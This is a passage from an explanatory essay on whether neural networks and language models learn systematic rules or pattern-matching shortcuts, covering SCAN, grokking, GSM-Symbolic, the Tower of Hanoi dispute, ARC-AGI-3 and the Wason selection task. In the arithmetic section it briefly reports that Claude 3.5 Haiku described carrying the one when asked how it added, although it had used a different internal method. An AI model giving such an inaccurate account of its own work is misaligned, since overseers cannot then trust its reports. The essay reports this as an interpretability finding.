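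Marcus's explanation applies to any network that trains each weight independently. The popular designs in 1998 generally did, but most language models now use the transformer, introduced in 2017, which applies the same weights at every position in a text. Suppose a network read Marcus's numbers one digit at a time and used one set of weights for all ten places. It could learn from the first nine places to copy a 1, and then copy a 1 in the tenth. Language models also split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so "blicket" is not a completely untrained unit. Marcus identified the cause correctly, and later designs avoid part of the problem by removing that cause. They still have trouble with features that never appear in training.

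### Marcus's case for combining networks with symbols

Marcus thought the brain could still be a network, but proposed that the network has to contain variables and operations on them. A computer's copy instruction copies whatever is in one memory register to another, so an 8-bit processor can copy 11111111 even if no earlier input ended in 1. A network could do something similar if it had a bank of units for each variable and a mechanism for copying the activity of one bank into another.

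In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) described the functions for which this question matters most. They apply to every input in their domain and give each one its own answer, as f(x) = x and f(x) = 2x do. Deciding whether a number is odd has only two possible answers, and a learner can practise both. But a learner that has to copy a new input may need to give an answer it has never given before, so assigning the input to a known category doesn't help.

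Marcus later extended this into a case for hybrid systems, which combine learned networks with explicit symbols. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) called for systems in which networks work alongside stored knowledge, reasoning and explicit models of the world. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that leading language models had improved partly because they could write and run computer programs. Because programs use variables and exact operations, he considers these models hybrids already.

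This is partly right, because a program that copies its input will copy anything, even if the network that wrote it makes mistakes when it copies long strings itself. But the network had to write the program, and writing a correct general procedure for a new problem requires stating a rule with variables in it. The network learned to do that from examples. Marcus's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how reliably networks execute rules than as a claim about what they can learn to express.

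### Concepts and clusters

The mathematician Sarah Constantin reached a similar conclusion from logic in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017). Constantin thought that larger versions of existing networks would not reach human-level intelligence.

Her argument starts from the fact that people can reason with quantifiers, as in "all men are mortal". Giving such a statement a probability requires first defining "man". If the data are pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, something has to divide the space of possible pictures into those that contain men and those that don't. "Man" must also keep the same meaning when a new camera takes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

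This led her to distinguish percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as all pictures that nearly match a stick figure. A concept stays the same when the raw data change. She thought that networks form percepts, that logic quantifies over concepts, and that nobody knew how to build concepts into a learning system. She therefore expected human-level AI to need a conceptual breakthrough.

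Constantin supported this by comparing neural networks to Bayesian networks, which are probability models that represent how variables depend on one another. If each weight in a neural network has a probability distribution instead of a single value, one can treat the whole network as a probability model and update it as data arrive. An ordinary neural network is then a simplified or restricted case of that model. Constantin inferred that any problem we don't know how to solve with a Bayesian network is also one we don't know how to solve with a neural network. Nobody could use Bayesian networks to assign probabilities to quantified statements in a coherent and general way, so she concluded that nobody could do it with neural networks either.

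The inference doesn't hold up, because not knowing how to do something in general doesn't mean we don't know how in a special case, which may be easier. Only impossibility carries over: if no member of a large class can do something, then no member of a smaller class inside it can. No general formula solves every fifth-degree equation with ordinary arithmetic and roots, yet x⁵ = 32 is easy to solve. Constantin conceded much of this. She noted that neural networks can be far larger and faster, and that certain calculations are guaranteed to work in networks without loops but not in Bayesian networks generally. She wrote that quantified statements might likewise be easier to handle in the restricted case, and that she would need to learn more.

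Her comparison also confuses probabilities about weights with probabilities about statements. No weight stands for "all men are mortal". A unit in a neural network can act as a logic gate, like the one that detects "both lit" in the two-lamp task. Enough gates make a computer, and a computer can run a program that proves theorems with quantifiers. So some setting of the weights in a large enough network, run repeatedly and with enough memory, can handle quantified logic. We don't yet know whether training would find such a setting without a designer who understands it.

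Convolutional networks, which had done well with images, were designed by people who already knew a good deal about vision. Constantin suspected, reasonably, that building networks that learn concepts would take a similar understanding of concepts. In an essay a month earlier, she described a video of a network playing Breakout, a game in which the player moves a bar to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network had found the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. But its bar moved in jerks instead of resting where the ball would land. She called this creative learning without conceptual learning, because the network had apparently not learned the law of reflection.

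The video is weak evidence because jerky movements lost no points, so even a network that could predict the ball's path perfectly would have had little reason to move smoothly. She also reported in her January essay that neural networks had brought no clear jump in language tasks, and suggested that the reason might be the limits of pattern recognition without concepts. Language has since become the area where large networks are most widely useful. The transformer, which appeared a few months after both essays, probably counts as a minor advance on her scale, where neural networks and the standard method of training them were major advances and convolutional networks were a minor one. She was right that AI would need at least minor advances, but networks achieved much more with them than she expected.

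### Tests with invented commands

In their 2018 paper *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake, who had led the paper on Frostbite, and the linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a direct test of systematicity. It contains about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and carry information forward.

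When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best networks got more than 99% of the remaining ones right. That result is weak evidence that the networks had learned rules, because nearly every test command closely resembled some of the training commands. So they also trained networks on the single command "jump", along with many commands that used other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The best network then got 1.2% of combinations like "jump twice" right, though a person who had learned what "twice" does to "walk" and "run" would find them trivial. In another version, the training commands called for up to 22 actions and the test commands for 24 or more, and the best network got about 21% right.

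The results depended heavily on the details of the data. The networks scored about 90% when the held-back command was "turn left" instead of "jump". The action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the training examples included it in many contexts, whereas JUMP appeared only by itself. Something similar happened with the last digit in Marcus's network.

Later systems did much better. In 2022 Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples that broke commands into smaller ones. The model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer commands. SCAN had been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data. Breaking up the commands was still essential, because the model scored only 16% on the longer commands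 with chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples show intermediate steps but don't first split the command.

Lake and Baroni suspected that ordinary training gives a network no practice in using new words systematically. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), they therefore trained a small transformer on about 100,000 tiny languages, each of which gave the invented words different meanings. The network saw a few examples from a language and then had to interpret new instructions in it. Memorising the meanings would not help with the next language, so the network had to practise working out what a word meant and combining it with others.

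The researchers gave the same kind of task to 25 people. After seeing 14 examples that paired invented words with sequences of coloured circles, the people interpreted about 81% of new instructions according to the underlying grammar. The network got about 82% when it chose answers by sampling from its probabilities. It also made similar errors, such as translating word by word and ignoring a word that changed the order, partly because the researchers had included such errors in its training. On SCAN's "jump" test, a network they trained the same way made errors on fewer than 1% of commands.

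The 2023 network is good evidence against the claim that a standard network can't be systematic, but weaker evidence that one can learn a rule that covers every case. It got everything wrong on the SCAN test with longer commands. It had learned to put new words into familiar arrangements, but not to extend those arrangements beyond the lengths it had practised. Someone who had learned the general rules for "twice" and "and" could, in principle, apply them to commands of any length.

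### An exact rule inside a small network

Test scores can't show whether a network uses a rule, because many different procedures give the same answers on a finite test. Researchers have therefore tried to work out the procedure from the network's weights and activity. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest success.

Researchers studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The clock in the study had 113 hours, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It first memorised those examples and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums rose steeply until it got nearly all of them right.

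The network had learned to place each number on a circle, like an hour on the clock, so that number a corresponds to an angle A. It stored the sine and cosine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the network did this with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

The network then gave every possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of A + B − C, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With one circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, a margin of only 0.002. The network used five circles, on which the numbers advance at different rates. The wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one circle to another, so adding the scores widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

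Nobody had programmed circles or trigonometry into the network. The researchers confirmed that it relied on them by removing the corresponding parts of its activity, which ruined its performance. They also found that the circles had been forming gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor.

This success shows that a network can learn an exact rule from examples. The rule even replaced memorised answers that already fitted the training data perfectly. But the task was tiny, the training was long, and the rule covers only the 113 numbers the network was trained on. If the researchers had left every sum that starts with 57 out of the training data, the network could not have learned where 57 belongs on the circle when it comes first, and Marcus's argument would apply unchanged.

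### Shortcuts and circles in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text in which sums are a small part. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several models answer short arithmetic problems and found no single procedure. Individual units responded to simple patterns in the numbers, and each raised the probability of all the answers that fitted its pattern. For 226 − 68, some units might favour every answer between 150 and 180, while others favour answers that end in 8. Both groups raise the probability of 158, so the model chooses it. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

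In 2025 two other groups found more orderly methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reported that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size, and add them in roughly the way the modular network does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

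These descriptions are closer than they first appear, because a unit that responds to answers ending in 8 detects a position on a circle with ten places, and a unit that responds to answers between 150 and 180 detects a position on the line. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the path for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in texts that were not about sums, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number. A component that does the same job whatever the text is about has one of the main properties of a rule. However, these models seem to lack a procedure that works for numbers of any length. An estimate of the answer's size and its last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers, but they leave most of the middle digits undetermined in a sum of two twenty-digit numbers.

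### Parts and roles inside trained networks

Two papers from August 2026 use Smolensky's tensor products to describe trained networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks had learned these representations without being designed to use them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* applies tensor products to language models. It treats the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a 2 in first place, a 1 in second and a 7 in third, with each pair multiplied and the results added.

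McCoy and colleagues start with a network whose inner workings are unknown, such as one that reverses lists of letters. Its first half turns a list into a vector, and its second half turns the vector into the reversed list. The researchers then build a formula that multiplies each letter's vector by a vector for its position, adds the products, and stretches or rotates the result. They fit the formula to the vectors that the first half produces. Finally, they replace the first half with the formula and check whether the second half still produces the right list.

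The formula worked in at least 99.98% of cases for each of ten networks when it described a letter's position by counting from both ends of the list. A formula that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly. Across four types of network and three tasks, the lowest average was 97.3%. Flexibility alone does not explain the good fits, because a formula that described each letter's position by its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the one that counted from both ends, which had 21.

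The researchers then found that, in seven language models, the vector for a full stop contains much of the preceding sentence, in a form that the same kind of formula can reproduce. For simple sentences like "the spy helped the poet", the formula preserved who helped whom every time. In longer sentences, the structure mostly reflected word order rather than grammar, which is less than Fodor and Pylyshyn would have wanted. The formula's vectors also didn't match the model's exactly. A separate network that the researchers had trained to reconstruct longer sentences did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the language models have the structure, but with noise in it.

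Researchers replaced the vectors for the input at every layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b while it solved problems in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, and its behaviour remained largely the same. When they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted a formula without using any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked for such sentences. The model must therefore represent a scientist as the subject much as it represents anyone else in that role.

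This is strong evidence against the fifth premise of the systematicity argument, at least for present networks. Their representations do have parts, and the same part contributes in the same way in different places. The result is more consistent with the fourth premise. McCoy and colleagues conclude that such structure is important for intelligent behaviour, because systems came to use symbols without being designed to. So Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that systematic thought requires this structure, but wrong about which systems could have it.

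A model can have structured representations without applying rules to them. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of these vectors but make no claim about how a model computes them. A language model could represent exactly where each number stands in a sum and still use shortcuts to answer it. The shortcuts would give the same answers as a rule on familiar problems, and the difference would appear only when someone changed the problem.

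## Do language models still succeed when a familiar problem is altered or a new one is set?

To test whether a model has learned a rule or a set of shortcuts, researchers reword a problem, choose a rarer version of it, or make it larger, without changing what solving it requires. They then check whether accuracy drops.

The results are easy to misread. A bigger problem has more steps, so even someone who knows the rule will make mistakes more often. An altered problem may also still be familiar, because language models' training text contains many variants of popular problems. It would help to know in advance which altered problems a pure pattern learner could solve.

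### What a pattern matcher can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching in a way that allows such predictions. To take an invented example, suppose a learner sees questions with three parts: a person, a relation, and a fact to find out about the related person. "Anna, mother, birthplace" and "Ben, teacher, birthplace" both have the answer "Leeds", because Anna's mother and Ben's teacher are the same woman, Carla, though no question or answer mentions her. If "Anna, mother" and "Ben, teacher" also lead to matching answers for "employer" and "age", the learner can start to treat the two pairs as interchangeable. Once it has seen that the answer to "Anna, mother, car" is "Volvo", it can give the same answer to "Ben, teacher, car", which it has never seen.

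The task is to compute f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ finds the person and f₂ finds the fact. Two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every one. The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments one or more times. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within this coverage. A learner that is reliably right outside it must be using something else, such as the fact that a sum is the same in either order.

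Researchers trained small transformers on tasks in which f₁ and f₂ were random tables over 50 symbols, so swapping fragments was the main thing the networks could exploit. After 10,000 training examples, the networks did best on new questions whose fragments had many shared contexts. On questions outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 50 symbols.

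Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n symbols, it can handle all new combinations of familiar parts once it has about n^c examples, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The number of examples a learner needs grows as a power of the number of symbols. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. In the experiments it was 2.26, so ten times as many symbols required about 180 times as many examples, while the number of possible questions grew a thousandfold. Making the network about 20 times larger barely changed the exponent. A task with one more step had an exponent of 2.58, which fell to 1.76 when the networks also learned to write down the intermediate results.

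This method fails almost completely on some tasks. Suppose the third part of a question can be "form of address". "Anna, mother" and "Ben, teacher" both pick out Carla, but Anna calls her "Mum" and Ben calls her "Miss". The answer now depends on the relation as well as the person, so the two pairs are no longer interchangeable. On a task with this structure, networks failed to generalize fully after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations of familiar parts. Much longer training brought accuracy to 96%, but the network still had no single internal representation of the intermediate result. Writing that result down helped but did not solve the problem.

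Real problems have more regularities than random tables, and nobody can compute the coverage of trillions of words of text. Researchers who test language models therefore use the frequency of a problem or its answer as a rougher guide.

### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to guess the next word would favour probable text even when a task has only one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

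A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the same procedure decodes both. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-shift cipher, but it decoded the 12-shift version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

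GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When reversing the order of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when given 7/5 and 31 instead.

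A program that applied the rule would do equally well in all these cases. But GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences exactly right, which a system that only recalled familiar text could hardly do. Most likely, it decoded unreliably and filled the gaps with probable words, as people do with smudged handwriting. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models made mistakes, because probability can't affect the score of a system that is always right. The size of these effects in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about models that make fewer mistakes.

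### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They also made harder versions with extra conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 a minute after ten minutes. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Another set of problems included remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

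The researchers tested 25 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When the names and numbers in the problems were changed, most models scored a few points lower, though GPT-4o's score barely fell. The drops may have occurred because the original problems had been in the models' training data. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. If those problems are only a sample, a score of 87% could easily be off by three or four points by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically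 significant on that view, but they maintain their own.

The irrelevant remarks are much stronger evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, o1-preview took 10% off current prices because the problem mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year. School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them could well learn to use every number.

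Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. The results for o1-preview fit this conclusion poorly. It did about as well with two extra conditions as on the original problems, so it could carry out longer calculations, but it misjudged which facts mattered. The researchers also didn't give the problems to people, who can get a familiar riddle wrong when one detail is changed.

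### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, several of the same researchers at Apple turned to models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow without any change in the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
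- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, a puzzle that takes at least 255 moves to solve.

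Two other results seemed harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write shorter chains of thought, although it had room for longer ones. The models also did no better when the prompt contained a complete procedure for solving the puzzle.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments were at fault. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A move takes about ten tokens to write and the models could produce at most 64,000, so they could not write out a full answer for more than 12 or 13 disks. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three, but the researchers counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got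 it right, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited their revised paper to five pairs. They noted that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they answered the objection about output limits well. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before any limit. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well below the limits and suggested that models chose to stop early, which can explain an unfinished list of moves but not an illegal move.

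The program is also weaker evidence than it looks. The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point to defend their decision not to let the models use programs.

#### Many small slips

A better explanation for the collapse is that small errors add up. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of getting each move wrong and never corrects a mistake. It would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves (0.997³¹), but only 46% with eight disks, 5% with ten, and practically none with 12. Its success rate collapses even though its error rate per move stays the same, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

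Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice causes such errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable word. The model still failed at eight disks, which rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model's internal calculations can still occasionally go wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with ten disks labelled in random order, so that a memorised solution would not fit. The researchers asked for longer and longer opening sequences of moves. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate. They took this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

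A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, although the individual moves are no harder. The models could also solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web. If so, this is the same kind of effect as with the ciphers.

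#### The reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks. They seldom broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the models it tested cut an answer short on puzzles with up to eight disks.

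Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes about 200 crossings, so length alone didn't make the model fail. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large case has a simple solution in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats. The small cases allow very few safe sequences, so the solver has to search for one.

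*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took the Tower of Hanoi much further, to a 20-disk puzzle that requires 1,048,575 moves. A program prompted the model for one move at a time. It repeated each prompt many times, discarded suspicious-looking answers, and accepted the first answer to lead every other by a fixed number of votes.

The arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. Suppose a single answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins with a probability of

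1 / (1 + 99⁴)

or about one in 96 million. The chance of even one mistake in a million moves is then about 1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be practically zero.

Voting removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model used a wrong method for the puzzle, it would repeat the same mistake and voting would select it. The result therefore supports the view that models can often find the right move at each step but can't do so reliably thousands of times in a row. That is a serious weakness compared with an ordinary computer program, but a person would also struggle to write out a million moves without a mistake.

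*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, to solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23 and continued until step 63, where it incorrectly marked the puzzle as solved. A later test, *LEAD* (2026), supplies the best strategy and requires the model to write the new position after every move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a wrongly recorded position.

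### Intelligence as learning efficiently

All these tests alter problems that models may have encountered before. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed starting from new problems instead. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. In his view, a chess program's brilliant play is little evidence of intelligence if its designers built in a lot of knowledge or let it practise for millions of games. By his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

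The definition fits the Frostbite comparison, in which people needed far less practice than the network. The definition also requires a fair starting point, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that relies only on basic knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder problems of this kind.

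ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly.

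Language models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in the organisers' own tests in September 2026.

#### Why Astra has two scores

Both scores come from the same model on the same unpublished games, but the harness differs. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it grows too long.

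OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. At the time, the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and removed the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but Astra's results support its explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the standard harness.

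The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with it. But the adapter gives a better comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%, still eight times as high.

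Other models' low scores may also be due largely to the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

#### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it made up for each game. In one note, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

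These notes matter because a high score alone doesn't show how a system got it. Astra stated general rules about an unfamiliar game and used them to plan, something Lake and his co-authors thought the Atari network could not do. It did this without a separate component for symbols or causal models, although it had learned from a huge amount of text and code before it saw the games.

### Which sceptical predictions failed

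The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 expected that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people, even when they solved a game. That prediction was wrong for these games, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a given action in a given situation always has the same result.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. After they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, it got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two. Later results count against this as a forecast about language models in general. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, so the test can no longer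 measure progress. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems. Developers changed much more than the amount of data in that time, so the improvement doesn't show that more data alone would have been enough.

Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. By that definition, Astra's play is good evidence that a language model can reason. The claim that language models only match new problems to similar ones from training is now hard to defend. But FrontierMath checks only final answers, and a model that solves hard problems could still be misled by an irrelevant remark about kiwis. High scores on new tests don't directly refute the findings about distraction and rare ciphers, and those experiments need to be repeated on current models.

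The results also do not contradict the theorem of Chang and colleagues, which describes how much data a learner needs if it relies only on swapping equivalent fragments. A system that learns a new game in a few dozen moves must be doing something more. So sceptics may have been right that pattern matching in this narrow sense is not enough, but wrong to assume that a network trained on examples could do nothing else.

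Their claim about efficiency still partly holds. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game, but not the text, code and practice used to train it. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, and by that standard a model that has read far more than any person could starts with a large advantage. Astra learns new games of this kind with less practice than people do, but only after training on vastly more data than a person encounters.

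## Do people reason by rules or by familiar patterns?

Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people often solve a problem but fail at a reworded version of it. When a language model fails in the same way, critics often conclude that it was matching patterns and not reasoning. Their argument assumes that people reason from abstract rules and would therefore pass both versions.

### Four cards and a rule

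Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the claim?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would disprove the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the claim allows either kind of letter behind an even number. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is not. Anyone who applies this rule will check the P card and the not-Q card, whatever P and Q stand for.

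*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the psychologist Peter Wason first gave this task to 128 students, only five got it right. Of the rest, most chose either A and 4 (46% of all students) or only A (33%). Wason found the mistake surprisingly hard to correct. Even after turning over the 7 and finding an A, participants claimed there had been no need to turn it. Mathematical training helps less than one might expect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved abstract versions less than half the time.

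In another version of the task, the four cards stand for people in a bar, with each person's drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides are "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 21. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people in 1982 to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers, 75% got the answer right, according to Nautilus.

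Both tasks have the form "if P, then Q", so a person who applied the logical rule would do equally well on both. Researchers reasoned the same way about GPT-4 when it decoded a common cipher better than a rare one. The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, though, because people in the bar task take the rule as given and look for who is breaking it, while people in the card task check whether the rule is true. That difference may explain some of the improvement.

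People may solve the familiar version by remembering similar cases. In a 1972 experiment described in Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, British participants did better when the rule was about postage for sealed and unsealed envelopes, at a time when unsealed mail was cheaper to send. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the improvement with Americans, which suggests that experience with the rule mattered. But few people have policed a bar, so such memories can't explain why people succeed with the rule about underage drinking. Psychology in Action concludes that people must use knowledge that is more general than specific memories but more concrete than formal logic. A general idea of what counts as breaking a permission rule would fit that description.

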